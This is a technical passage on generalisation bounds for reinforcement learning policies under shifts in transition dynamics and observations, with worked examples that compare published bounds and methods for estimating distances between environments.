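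Such limits can be too loose to explain a method's success. In Zhang and colleagues' recycling-robot problem, a robot can search for cans or wait for people to bring them. Searching succeeds with probability 0.85 to 0.9 in the seven source environments but only 0.1 in the target environment. Zhang and colleagues used a radius of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.95, and with these values the limit on the shortfall is 95 per cent of the range of returns. The pessimistic methods still learned to wait, while the non-robust ones searched at every battery level and did badly.

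### From the edge of the uncertainty set

Suppose the certificate covers every kernel within σ of a nominal kernel P₀, and an evaluation kernel Q lies at a distance δ > σ from P₀. Mix the two kernels:

I = (1 − σ/δ) P₀ + (σ/δ) Q.

At every state-action pair, I is a proper probability distribution, since it is a weighted average of two. Its distance from P₀ is σ/δ times the distance between Q and P₀, which is at most σ. Its distance from Q is the remaining share, at most δ − σ. So I is in the uncertainty set, the policy's return in I is at least C, and

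return in Q ≥ C − L(δ − σ).

No kernel in the set is closer to Q than δ − σ, since otherwise the triangle inequality would put Q less than δ from P₀. The directed distance from Q to the set is therefore exactly δ − σ.

This argument works only if the certificate covers the whole ball of kernels, or at least the mixtures on the way to Q. A drone certificate that covers wind speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second may not cover these mixtures. If we mix the kernels for still air and a strong wind, the drone meets one or the other at random on each step, rather than a steady breeze.

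### The machine, by every route

Suppose the nominal machine never fails, σ = 0.01, and the evaluation machine fails with probability 0.02. The actual return in evaluation is then 33.56.

| Starting point | Penalty | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal return, 100 | L(0.02) = 66.44 | 33.56 |
| Certificate, 50.25 | L(0.01) = 49.75 | 0.50 |
| Certificate, 50.25 | Classical bound at 0.01, 99 | −48.75 |
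| Nominal return, 100 | Classical bound at 0.02, 198 | −98 |

The direct bound from the nominal return is exact because this pair of environments attains Lobel and Parr's bound. Going through the certificate leaves almost no return guaranteed. The certificate already includes the worst loss over the first 0.01, but the penalty for the second 0.01 is calculated as if the machine in the intermediate environment never broke.

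A client who knows σ and δ in addition to the certificate can recover part of this. Suppose Q is the worst kernel within δ of P₀. Because the adversary has radius δ at every state-action pair, the values under Q span at most 1/(1−γ(1−δ)), which is 33.56 here instead of 100. We can then apply the exact formula for the gap to I and Q, with the occupancy from I and the values from Q. A misdirected transition lowers the return by at most 33.56, so the total loss is at most 99 × 0.01 × 33.56 = 33.22. This raises the guaranteed return from 0.50 to 17.03, and the guarantee holds for every kernel within δ of P₀.

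### When a chain still helps

Even when the nominal return is available, starting from the certificate sometimes gives a better bound. Suppose the machine has a repair crew that nominally restores it after one broken step. In the worst case within σ = 0.01, the machine fails with probability 0.01 and so does each repair. The certificate is 99.01, because a breakdown now reduces the return only slightly. For evaluation kernels up to 0.02 from nominal, the direct bound is still 100 − 66.44 = 33.56, but the certificate gives 99.01 − 49.75 = 49.26. In general, the certificate gives the higher bound when the policy's worst loss inside the set is less than L(δ) − L(δ−σ), which is 16.69 here. An evaluator who has both the nominal return and the certificate can compute both bounds and use the higher one.

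The client often has to start from the certificate. For example, a vendor may disclose a certificate and a radius but not the nominal return or the returns in individual training environments.

A chain is also useful when we only know the distances between neighbouring environments. Suppose engineers know that a network's dynamics change by at most 0.001 per month. After a year, the distance from the original kernel is at most 0.012, so the loss of return is at most L(0.012) = 54.3. Adding twelve monthly bounds on the loss would instead give 108.1, which is more than the largest possible loss. If they measure the return after nine months, they can restart the chain from there. The remaining distance is at most 0.003, so the return at the end of the year is at most 22.9 below the measured return.

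With some data from the evaluation environment, it may be better to centre the uncertainty set on an estimate of that environment than to extend a chain from the training environment. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) does this by estimating the target kernel from limited target samples and known facts about how source and target are related. The radius then has to cover only the error in the estimate, which may be much smaller than the distance between source and target. If the estimated failure probability is 0.02, with an error of at most 0.002, the worst machine in the new set fails with probability 0.022 and returns 31.47.

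## When only the agent's observations change

The bounds so far subtract a penalty for changes in the transition kernel. But an evaluation environment can have the same dynamics as the training environment and only look different, for example when a game has new background colours or a robot that learned by daylight works under lamps. If we compute the kernel distance from what the agent sees, it can reach its maximum even though the policy's behaviour does not change.

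Suppose the agent that runs the machine sees it only through a camera. The training photos are taken in daylight and the evaluation photos by lamplight, so no photo belongs to both sets. If we treat each photo as a state, daylight photos lead only to daylight photos, and lamplight photos only to lamplight photos. For a machine in the same condition, the two distributions over next photos don't overlap, so the total variation distance between them is 1. The starting photos differ too, which breaks the assumption that all environments share a starting distribution. The difference in return is then limited only by the full range of 100, even though a policy that ignores the lighting loses no return.

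### Moving the difference into the policy

The remedy is to work with the underlying states. *Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes each environment by a rendering function f, which turns every underlying state s into an observation f(s). All environments share the same kernel, rewards and starting distribution over underlying states, and differ only in f. Each f is one-to-one, so under a given f, an observation determines the underlying state.

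A policy π that chooses actions from images amounts, under rendering f, to a policy that chooses them from states:

μ_f(a|s) = π(a|f(s)).

One image-based policy in two renderings is therefore the same thing as two state-based policies in one environment. Each of these has its own probabilities of moving from state to state, P_f(s'|s) = Σ μ_f(a|s) P(s'|s,a), summed over actions. For two renderings f and g,

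Σ |P_f(s'|s) − P_g(s'|s)| ≤ Σ Σ |μ_f(a|s) − μ_g(a|s)| P(s'|s,a) = Σ |μ_f(a|s) − μ_g(a|s)|.

The left side sums over next states, the middle over next states and actions, and the right over actions. The last step holds because the next-state probabilities for each action sum to 1. Halving both ends gives total-variation distances, so the state-to-state kernels are no further apart than the action distributions. They can be closer, for example if the policy switches between two buttons that do the same thing.

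Xie and colleagues call a policy R-robust if R is the largest such distance between action distributions, over all states and all pairs of renderings:

R = sup over s, f and g of TV(μ_f(·|s), μ_g(·|s)).

The argument with two copies of the agent now gives a bound on return. Run one copy under f and the other under g. While they are in the same state, they choose different actions with probability at most R, and if they choose the same action they can move to the same next state. A reward may depend on the action, so the copies can already earn different amounts at the first step. The probability that they have agreed up to and including step t is at least (1−R)^(t+1), and so

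|J_f(π) − J_g(π)| ≤ Σ γ^t × [1 − (1−R)^(t+1)] = R / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γR)).

This is Lobel and Parr's bound for an environment whose kernel and rewards both shift by R. Subtracting it from a certificate on the training renderings gives a guarantee for every other rendering that R covers.

The machine example can attain the bound. Suppose the machine never breaks by itself, but pressing the overhaul button wrecks it and earns nothing on that step. The policy never presses the button in daylight, but in lamplight it does so with probability 0.01 per step while the machine works. The return falls from 100 in daylight to 49.75 in lamplight, a loss of 50.25, which equals the bound for R = 0.01.

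The argument doesn't require the rendering to stay fixed during a run, so the bound also covers flickering lights. It can also cover a change in dynamics. If the transition kernels differ by at most δ, the copies stay together through a step with probability at least (1−R)(1−δ). With R and δ both at 0.01, the loss is at most 66.7.

### The 2019 version of the bound

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019) proved an earlier bound of this kind in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, using the same step from action distributions to kernels. For each state and pair of renderings, they divide the distance between the policy's action distributions by the distance between the two images. The largest such ratio is the policy's Lipschitz constant K. If the two images of every state are at most d apart, the action distributions differ by at most Kd.

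Their proof adds up the probability of separating, step by step, and stops counting at 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, which removes a factor of 2 from their constant, the result is

|J_f(π) − J_g(π)| ≤ Σ γ^t × min(1, (t+1)Kd) ≤ Kd / (1−γ)².

The table compares both forms with the bound above, taking R = Kd and γ = 0.99.

| R, or Kd | Slaoui and colleagues, simple form | Slaoui and colleagues, capped form | Following the shared probability |
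|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63.4 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 95.6 | 91.7 |

With the constant K, a slight change of colour incurs a smaller penalty than a drastic one, whereas R is a single number for the most harmful pair of renderings.

### Two policies in an unseen rendering

Xie and colleagues use R for a different comparison, between the old and new versions of a policy in renderings the learner has never seen. Algorithms such as PPO improve a policy in small steps, and the theory behind them bounds the new policy's return by limiting how far it moves from the old one. The learner can measure that movement only in the training renderings.

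Let π be the old policy and π̃ the new one, with state-based versions μ_f and μ̃_f. The training term D_train is the average of TV(μ̃_f, μ_f) over the training renderings and over the states that the old policy visits in them. D_eval is the same average over the unseen renderings. Let σ_train be the largest distance between the two policies at any state in any training rendering. Theorem 3.7 of the paper is

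D_eval ≤ D_train + (1 + 2γσ_train/(1−γ)) R_π + R_π̃.

For the proof, take an unseen rendering g and a training rendering f. Two uses of the triangle inequality lead from the new policy in g to the old policy in g by way of f. At every state,

TV(μ̃_g, μ_g) ≤ TV(μ̃_g, μ̃_f) + TV(μ̃_f, μ_f) + TV(μ_f, μ_g).

The two versions of the new policy are at most R_π̃ apart, and those of the old policy are at most R_π apart. The remaining term is TV(μ̃_f, μ_f), the disagreement between the policies in the training rendering. D_train averages this term over the states the old policy visits in f, but bounding D_eval requires an average over the states it visits in g. By the occupancy-shift lemma, these two occupancies differ by at most γR_π/(1−γ) in total variation, or twice that in L1 distance. The disagreement never exceeds σ_train, so changing the occupancy adds at most 2γσ_trainR_π/(1−γ). Averaging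 over all training and unseen renderings completes the proof.

With γ = 0.99, σ_train = 0.1 and both policies at R = 0.01, the theorem gives D_train + 0.218. The two robustness terms contribute 0.01 each, and the change in occupancy contributes the remaining 0.198.

The factor of 2 in that correction is unnecessary, as in the simulation lemma, and removing it lowers the addition to 0.119. Tracking the shared probability tightens the bound on the distance between the occupancies to γR_π/(1−γ+γR_π), which is 0.497 here instead of 0.99. This lowers the addition further, to 0.070.

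In this example, the original theorem is weaker than a bound that doesn't use occupancies. The disagreement in the training rendering is at most 0.1 at every state, so the triangle inequality alone limits D_eval to 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.12. The theorem's bound is at least 0.218, even if D_train is zero. It can improve on the triangle-inequality bound only if R_π is below (1−γ)/(2γ), which is 0.00505 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.999, the value in the paper's experiments, the correction alone would be 1.998, so the theorem would give no information, because a total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

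### From policy distance to return

A small D_eval does not mean a good return. If the new policy is the same as the old one, D_eval is zero, but both may press the overhaul button as soon as the lamps come on. To reach returns, Xie and colleagues combine the theorem with two bounds on the effect of a policy update. Their corollary is

average return over all renderings ≥ L − C_train D_train − C_π R_π − C_π̃ R_π̃ − 2r_max(1−Z)/(1−γ).

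Here L is the new policy's training return as estimated from the old policy's runs, and r_max is the largest absolute reward. Z is the probability that a randomly drawn rendering belongs to the training set. The last term is the same penalty for unseen mass as in Xie and Zhang's bound. It contains neither R nor D_train, so making the policy more robust cannot reduce it.

A policy with R = 0 takes the same actions in every rendering, so it earns the same return in all of them. But the corollary still subtracts 200 when γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and Z is close to 0. The proof adds this penalty because it treats the old policy's returns in unseen renderings as unrelated to its returns in training, although the set-up gives every rendering the same dynamics and rewards.

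Bounding the return directly avoids the problem. The average over all renderings differs from the training average only through the unseen share, 1−Z, and each unseen rendering loses at most the amount derived earlier. So

average return over all renderings ≥ training average − (1−Z) × R / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γR)).

This penalty is zero if the policy is perfectly robust or if training covers every rendering. For R = 0.001 and Z near 0, it is 9.1.

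The corollary's other constants are also very large. They contain the largest advantage, which is how much better or worse a single action can be than the policy's average choice. At γ = 0.99, with Z near 0 and the two policies at most 0.1 apart everywhere, a policy with R = 0.01 incurs a penalty C_π R_π of about 865 even if the largest advantage is only 1. The largest possible return is 100. Xie and colleagues write that they did not aim for the tightest bound, only to show that robustness to irrelevant features contributes to generalisation. The direct bound supports that conclusion better than their corollary does.

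A policy can also have a small R, or a small evaluation gap, and still perform poorly, so a guarantee needs a good certificate on the training renderings as well as a small R. Learning algorithms may have to trade return against robustness. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) compares ordinary policy optimisation with a version designed for adversarial robustness and finds that the two aims are consistent in theory but conflict in practice.

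### Why training images cannot certify R

The supremum in the definition of R runs over all renderings, including those in the evaluation family. Two policies could act identically on every daylight photo and never press the overhaul button there. By lamplight, the first could continue to act the same way while the second presses the button at once. The first would then have R = 0 and the second R = 1, but we could not distinguish them with any amount of daylight data. Testing on a random sample of renderings can show that large changes in behaviour are rare, but cannot rule them out.

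An evaluator who can produce the evaluation images can render each state as it appears in training and in evaluation, feed both images to the policy and compare the action probabilities. This requires no rewards or runs in the evaluation environment, and only the states that the policy visits in training need to be checked. If the occupancy-weighted average distance between the action distributions at those states is Ē, the return changes by at most Ē/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, an average distance of 0.001 limits the change to 10. If the renderings form a continuous range, such as all brightness levels, the evaluator also needs a limit on how quickly the policy's behaviour changes between the levels tested, which a proved upper bound on K would provide.

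### Mutual distillation on Procgen

Xie and colleagues propose a training method that they expect to lower R. In their example, an agent that collects coins happens to train in red rooms with the coin on its right and cyan rooms with the coin on its left, so it may learn to go right when it sees red. A second agent whose rooms have coins on both sides would find that this rule fails, so making the two agents agree should discourage the rule.

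Mutual Distillation Policy Optimization trains two PPO agents at once. The agents start from different random weights and collect their own data. Each agent's objective penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two agents' action distributions on the same observations.

The penalty pushes two agents to behave alike on the same image, whereas R measures how much one agent's behaviour differs between two images of the same state, so the penalty does not act on R directly. If both agents see red rooms only with coins on the right, they can both learn the wrong rule that red means the coin is on the right, and still agree perfectly. Whether mutual distillation lowers R therefore has to be tested experimentally.

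As in Xie and Zhang's experiments, the agents trained on 500 Procgen levels and were tested on levels from the full distribution. Training used the hard settings and lasted 50 million steps, a quarter of the benchmark's usual 200 million. Over three random seeds, mutual distillation generalised better than PPO in every game, with large improvements in Bigfish, Dodgeball and Fruitbot. Adding the same penalty to another algorithm, Simple Policy Optimization, raised the test score from 1.04 to 4.62 in Bigfish and from 6.06 to 8.65 in Starpilot.

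PPO still did not match mutual distillation when Xie and colleagues doubled its network size, batch size and number of steps. They tested this because two agents see more data than one, which could explain mutual distillation's gain without any change in robustness. In Fruitbot, the enlarged PPO nearly matched mutual distillation on the training levels but did far worse on the test levels.

They also froze the encoders, the parts of the networks that turn images into features, and trained new policies on top of them. Policies trained on the encoder from mutual distillation generalised better than those trained on PPO's encoder. This suggests that the benefit comes at least partly from the features the encoder extracts.

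The most direct evidence about R comes from distorting the images. At each of 100 consecutive steps, Xie and colleagues passed the current frame through 100 randomly initialised convolutional layers, a kind of image filter, and measured how much the policy's action distribution changed. One version of the paper reports the averages as Kullback–Leibler divergences, which have no upper limit. Several are far above 1, so they should not be read as values of R. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is at most the square root of half the average divergence.

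| Game | PPO, average divergence | Mutual distillation, average divergence | Limit on average total variation, mutual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heist | 1.38 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Bossfight | 8.19 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Jumper | 10.92 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Fruitbot | 6.41 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| Maze | 5.79 | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| Miner | 12.44 | 2.08 | 1 |

Mutual distillation made the policies much less sensitive to these distortions, as the hypothesis predicts. But the figures are averages over random filters, whereas R is a supremum over the renderings that matter, so none of them is an upper limit on R. They are also much too large for a useful guarantee. With γ = 0.999 and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1,000. Even if R were 0.16, the best value in the table, the return could change by up to 995. Guaranteeing a change below 100 would require an R of about 0.0001.

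Another reason the theory matches the benchmark only loosely is that Procgen levels differ in layout as well as appearance. Each level of Maze, for instance, is a different maze, and moving a wall changes which states an action can lead to. Making the layout part of the state keeps a single transition kernel, but then the levels no longer share a starting distribution. Better scores on new levels may therefore reflect better handling of new layouts, which R does not measure.

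### Training on two pictures of the same state

In Slaoui and colleagues' method, the agent acts in only one version of the environment. For each state it visits, the training procedure also produces a second image with randomly altered colours, and the objective penalises the squared distance between the network's features for the two images.

They checked their bound on a 3×3 grid where an agent has to reach a goal without stepping into a fire. The observation includes a number, +5 or −5, that is irrelevant to the task. The problem is small enough that they could calculate K from the agent's action probabilities and compare the bound with the actual difference in return. A stronger penalty lowered both. Two paths to the goal are equally good, and agents trained with the penalty took the same one whatever the number was. Agents trained by ordinary domain randomisation did so 86 per cent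 of the time.

In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the background varied over half of all possible colours. Across these backgrounds, the standard deviation of the network's estimates of a state's value was 10.1 for an agent trained only on white, 6.2 for one trained with randomised colours and 3.7 for one trained on white with the penalty. In a car-racing game with backgrounds of any colour, the agent trained with ordinary randomisation failed to learn the task, while the penalised agent learned it and drove well against a wide range of backgrounds.

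When Slaoui and colleagues penalised differences in the network's output instead of its features, stronger penalties made the pole-balancing agent's behaviour more consistent across colours but hurt its training and its return. Penalising differences in the features did not harm either in their experiments.

Neither the penalised agent nor the randomised one did well on backgrounds darker than any in the training range. Slaoui and colleagues note that their penalty covers only the colours used in training and guarantees nothing beyond them. They recommend making the range as wide as possible and ensuring that it includes the target environment, which requires knowing something about the target in advance.

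## How the distance to the evaluation environments can be known

Every bound so far takes the distance between the training and evaluation environments as given. In practice, someone applying a bound can calculate the distance if the family of evaluation environments is specified, for example as a range of wind speeds. If they have only a sample of transitions from the evaluation environment, they can estimate the distance, with some probability of error. If they have neither, they have to assume it.

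### A specified range of parameters

Suppose the machine's failure probability depends on its load w, with p = 0.01w². The certificate covers loads from 0 to 1, and the client will run loads up to 1.4. At a load of 1.4 the failure probability is 0.0196, and the nearest training machine has 0.01, so the directed distance from E to T is 0.0096. Nothing in this calculation is random, so the distance is certain if the formula and the range are right.

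Engineers often don't know the formula but can put an upper limit on how fast the probabilities change. The slope is 0.02w, which is at most 0.028 for loads up to 1.4, so the distance is at most 0.028 × 0.4 = 0.0112. Extrapolating from the slope at the edge of the training range, 0.02, would give 0.008, which is less than the true distance. The limit on the slope therefore has to hold all the way to the evaluation environments, and training runs alone can't establish that. With several parameters, the bound is the sum of each parameter's maximum slope times its range. Fickinger and colleagues argue that transition probabilities typically vary smoothly with mass or friction, even when a robot's contacts with the ground make its motion abrupt.

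Some parameters move an object instead of setting a probability. Awad and colleagues convert such a displacement into a bound on the total variation distance. Suppose a trolley can stop only at marks 10 cm apart, and a change in motor gain displaces its stopping point by at most 1 cm on average. Any probability that moves must move at least 10 cm, so at most a tenth of the total probability can move, and the distance is at most 0.1. If the marks were 1 cm apart, the same displacement would allow a distance of 1, because total variation does not depend on how far apart two positions are. The average displacement must be measured between the marks where the trolley stops, since rounding can turn a tiny shift into a jump to the next mark.

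A parameter range covers only differences in the parameters it includes. If the client's machine also has a worn bearing and the range doesn't include bearing wear, the calculated distance is still correct for the specified family, but the machine is outside that family.

### Estimating the distance from samples

Suppose the client knows the training kernel and has n transitions from the evaluation environment, all from the same state-action pair. The obvious method is to count how often each next state occurs and compare these frequencies with the training probabilities.

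If a next state has probability p, its observed frequency has variance p(1−p)/n. Awad and colleagues show that no unbiased estimator can have a smaller variance without further information. The typical error in each frequency is therefore about √(p(1−p)/n). Total variation adds up the absolute errors over all next states, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. With S possible next states, the sum is largest when they are all equally likely, and the expected distance between the estimated and true distributions is at most

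½ × √((S−1)/n).

This is only the average error. Changing one sample changes the distance by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of independent samples, the error therefore exceeds its average by more than 1.22/√n with probability at most 5 per cent. The table shows how many samples are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence.

| Possible next states | Samples at one state-action pair |
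|---|---|
| 2 | 29,700 |
| 11 | 78,700 |
| 101 | 387,000 |
| 1,001 | 2.9 million |

Estimating the distance to within 0.001 takes a hundred times as many samples as estimating it to within 0.01. For finite state spaces, Awad and colleagues suggest specialised estimators, but these reduce the dependence on the number of states, S, only by a logarithmic factor.

These numbers are for the least favourable distribution. If the machine's true failure probability is 0.02, about 750 steps in the working state are enough to estimate it to within 0.01, because a rare event has a small variance. Estimation takes many steps when many next states are all reasonably likely.

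With too few samples, the method finds a difference between identical environments. Suppose both environments have the same 100 equally likely next states, and the client has 100 samples. On average, about 37 of the states don't appear in the sample, so the estimated distance is about 0.37, although the true distance is 0. Adding the allowance for sampling error to this estimate gives an upper limit that is valid but too high to be useful.

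The client also needs samples from every pair that enters the bound. For the uniform bounds, these are all the pairs in the environment, and a pair without data has to count as distance 1. For the occupancy-weighted bounds, the client needs samples only from the pairs that the policy visits in training.

### From a fitted model to a distance

Most practitioners don't count transitions pair by pair. They fit a model to all the data at once, usually by maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the observed transitions the highest probability. Its quality is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the real kernel Q to the model P:

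KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(s') log( Q(s') / P(s') ).

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on total variation:

TV(Q, P) ≤ √( KL(Q‖P) / 2 ).

How much the conversion loses depends on the distributions.

| Case | True distance | KL divergence | Limit from Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: 0.5 in the model, 0.51 in reality | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |
| Web service from earlier | 0.2 | 0.092 | 0.215 |
| Failure probability 0.01 in the model, 0.02 in reality | 0.01 | 0.0039 | 0.044 |
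| Failure probability 0.01 in the model, 0 in reality | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.071 |
| Failure probability 0 in the model, 0.01 in reality | 0.01 | Infinite | None |

Pinsker's inequality is almost exact for the coin but loose for rare events. For the machine that fails with probability 0.02, it raises Lobel and Parr's bound on the loss from 49.7 to 81.4. In the last row, the model assigns probability zero to an outcome that does happen, so the divergence is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound.

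Because the square root is concave, the inequality also holds for averages, as in the Procgen results, so an evaluator can use one average over the data instead of a separate estimate at each pair. The result then applies only to the distribution of pairs in the data, and the evaluator still has to know the divergence.

### Fitting a distribution over simulators

Fickinger and colleagues study offline domain randomisation, which uses individual transitions recorded from the real system under an unknown policy to decide how to randomise the simulator. The method fits a Gaussian distribution over the simulator's physical parameters by maximum likelihood, then draws the parameters from that distribution.

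They prove that the fitted distribution concentrates on the true parameters as the data grow. Under their basic assumptions it converges in probability, meaning that a large error becomes ever less likely. If the log-likelihood also changes at a limited rate with the fitted parameters, it converges almost surely. Neither result bounds the error in the parameters after a given number of transitions. The proof of almost-sure convergence does bound the error in the log-likelihood for a finite sample. Turning that into a bound on the parameter error would require knowing how quickly the likelihood falls as the parameters move away from their true values, which depends on the unknown real system.

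The data cover only the states and actions visited by the policy that collected them. If that policy never pressed the machine's overhaul button, a simulator in which the button wrecks the machine and one in which it makes the machine unbreakable fit the data equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that the estimate then approaches a set of parameters that are indistinguishable given the data. They can't bound the size of this set without further assumptions. In the overhaul example, it contains two transition kernels at total-variation distance 1.

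The assumption that the data identify the parameters can fail even when coverage is complete. Suppose the parameter is the failure probability p. A distribution that makes p equally likely to be 0 or 0.02 gives every single transition the same probability as one that fixes p at 0.01. But a simulator that draws p once per episode has an average return of 66.78 under the first distribution and 50.25 under the second. Records of whole episodes could distinguish the two, because they show whether failures cluster in particular episodes.

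For a real system that no simulator in the family can represent, Fickinger and colleagues add a closeness penalty. Let q be the transition kernel averaged over the fitted distribution, and Δ the largest total variation distance between q and the real kernel. For a task of H steps,

shortfall in reality ≤ shortfall in the fitted model + 2H²Δ,

where the shortfall is how far the policy falls below the best possible return. Their theorem has 4H²Δ, but the proof gives 2H²Δ, and the fixed-horizon bound derived earlier lowers the penalty to H(H−1)Δ. For 100 steps and Δ = 0.001, these come to 40, 20 and 9.9 out of a possible 100. The inequality holds with certainty for the true Δ, but the method doesn't estimate Δ.

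If the family contains the real system and the data identify it, the penalty goes to zero. Otherwise some of the penalty remains, however much data is collected. Fickinger and colleagues describe this remainder as the best approximation error achievable within the family, but maximum likelihood doesn't generally minimise Δ. Suppose the real machine never fails on day shifts and fails with probability 0.02 on night shifts, while the simulator has a single failure probability for both. If 90 per cent of the data come from day shifts, the best fit is 0.002, which is 0.018 away from the true value at night. A setting of 0.01 would fit the data worse but would be only 0.01 away on both shifts.

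### Adding what is known about the source

Awad and colleagues, who centre their uncertainty set on an estimate of the target, choose the kernel that makes their few target transitions most likely, subject to a constraint that links it to the known source kernel. The constraint is what they call side information, and it takes one of four forms:

- The target is within a known distance of the source, in total variation or Wasserstein distance.
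- No transition is more than B times as likely in the target as in the source.
- The average of some feature of the next state, such as velocity, is close to its average in the source.
- The two kernels have the same parametric form and share most of their parameters, so only the others need estimating.

Such constraints reduce the data needed because they leave less to estimate. A distribution over S next states has S−1 free probabilities, and knowing an average exactly removes one of them.

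Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the estimated and true target kernels. Awad and colleagues allow for robust training, with uncertainty sets of equal radius around both kernels. Their training error is the difference between the learned policy's robust value on the estimated set and the best robust value on the target set, and is at most 2δ/(1−γ)². Their evaluation error is how far the learned policy's robust value on the target set falls below the best one, and is at most 4δ/(1−γ)². As in the simulation lemma, using the range of the values would halve both constants. Both bounds hold with certainty, but only for the true δ.

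The distance constraint limits δ before any data are collected. If the estimate and the target both lie within d of the source, they are at most 2d apart. Using the source itself as the estimate gives a tighter limit of d. The constraint improves the guarantee only once the data have brought the estimate closer to the target.

For shared parameters, Awad and colleagues also give a result with a stated probability. They assume that the kernel changes at a limited rate L as the parameters change, and that there are n samples at every state-action pair. If d₀ parameters remain to be estimated, an uncertainty set of radius

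L × C₀ × √(d₀/n)

around the estimate contains the target with probability at least 1−δ₁. The policy's robust value over this set is then a lower bound on its return in the target. They prove only that a suitable constant C₀ exists, so the result gives a rate of improvement instead of a radius that a client could compute. In an appendix they give the rate as d₀/√n, which is slower when several parameters are unknown.

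The theory requires data from every state-action pair, regardless of which pairs the policy visits, and the experiments meet this requirement by sampling pairs uniformly at random. Logs from a working system would normally contain many samples of some pairs and none of others. For a pair with no data, the method uses a default such as the source kernel.

They tested the estimators on six standard control and grid-world tasks. In one of these, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4×4 grid of ice with holes in it. From a typical square, its move succeeds with probability 0.12 in the source and 0.58 in the target, and the two kernels are 0.46 apart. At γ = 0.99, Lobel and Parr's bound for that distance allows a loss of 97.9 out of 100, so a certificate from the source would guarantee almost nothing about performance in the target.

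Side information clearly improved performance in the target over using the samples alone, even when both methods started from the source kernel. The best variant limited how much more likely each individual transition could be. However, Awad and colleagues set all these limits using the true target kernel, which a client wouldn't have. The experiments therefore measure the benefit of correct side information, but don't test how well the method works with limits that an engineer has guessed.

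They also checked the evaluation bound on Frozen Lake, computing δ from the true kernel and comparing the bound with the actual evaluation error. The error stayed below the bound at every sample size, with and without robust training, and both the error and the bound fell as the samples increased. But the bound can still be too large to use. With 10,000 samples per pair, the most they used, an estimate without side information would be about 0.01 from the target in total variation. At γ = 0.99, the evaluation bound would then be 400, four times the largest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Lowering it to 10 would take more than 3.8 million samples per pair, even with the sharper constant.

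### Fitting the simulator where policies go

Dann and colleagues try to make the simulator accurate for the policies that people will train in it. They set up a game in which one player picks the policy whose returns differ most between the simulator and reality, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce the difference.

In one version, the simulator player minimises the log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the simulator gives to each real transition. The average runs over the state-action pairs that the chosen policy visits in reality. By Pinsker's inequality and the occupancy-weighted bound, the difference in return, averaged over the rounds of the game, is at most

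γ/(1−γ)² × √( ½ × (best average loss + regret per round) ).

The best average loss is that of the single best simulator in hindsight, and the regret is how much the player's loss exceeds that simulator's. The guarantee applies only on average over the policies played, and it holds with certainty if the losses are exact. Estimating the losses from samples adds error.

The log-loss overstates the simulator's error because it is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the real environment, which measures how unpredictable the environment is. Even a perfect simulator of the web service has a log-loss of 1.03, for which Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.72 on the distance. The entropy is the same for every simulator and cancels out of the regret, so the bound also holds with the KL divergence in place of the loss. But computing that divergence requires knowing the real kernel or estimating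 its entropy separately.

Their other approach uses a critic, a function that gives each transition a score between −1 and 1 and is meant to score real transitions higher than simulated ones. The total variation distance is exactly half the largest possible difference between the average scores of real and simulated transitions. For the web service, the best critic gives success a score at one end of the range and the other two outcomes a score at the opposite end. The average scores differ by 0.4, so the distance is 0.2.

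A critic needs only samples from both kernels, but a limited critic may miss a real difference between them, so a low score does not prove that the simulator is accurate. The theorem of Dann and colleagues adds one term for this critic error and another for sampling error, and then holds with probability 1−δ, where δ is the chosen chance of failure. It applies to every policy whose visits the data cover to within a factor κ, with a penalty proportional to κ. Nobody can measure the critic error of a large neural network directly, so in practice the resulting figure still depends partly on an assumption about that error.

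Like Fickinger and colleagues, they consider simulators that can't represent reality. They argue that maximum likelihood may waste a simple model's capacity on irrelevant noise, such as the television static in the earlier example, whereas their game would avoid this. It does if the game is played over returns, but a total variation critic still counts the missing static as an error.

The experiments used a critic based on Wasserstein distance. In five simulated control tasks, the initial data under-represented the regions where the dynamics change sharply, as when a foot hits the ground. The table gives prediction errors for three of the tasks.

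| Task | Whole space, likelihood | Whole space, policy-aware | Sensitive regions, likelihood | Sensitive regions, policy-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.178 | 0.081 |
| Hopper | 0.100 | 0.068 | 0.140 | 0.075 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.232 | 0.134 | 0.235 | 0.135 |

The pendulum simulator became less accurate on average but more accurate where it mattered. However, the likelihood method learned only from the initial data, while the policy-aware method also collected new transitions where its errors were large. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better data rather than from the game.

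In another experiment, both methods collected their own data for a million steps in the real task. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished simulator. Policies trained in the policy-aware simulator came close to the best real return in all four tasks, while those trained in the likelihood simulator failed in three. These results are good evidence that the choice of data matters for transfer, but they don't provide a total variation distance to use in a bound.

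### When the evaluation family is unknown

Suppose two clients buy the same policy, trained on the same machines. The first client's machines fail with probability 0.01, like the worst training machine, and the second client's fail with probability 0.5. The training data are the same for both, so any method that calculates the distance from those data alone must give both clients the same answer. An answer below 0.49 understates the distance for the second client. An unknown environment could differ from training in any way, so only an answer of 1 is always safe.

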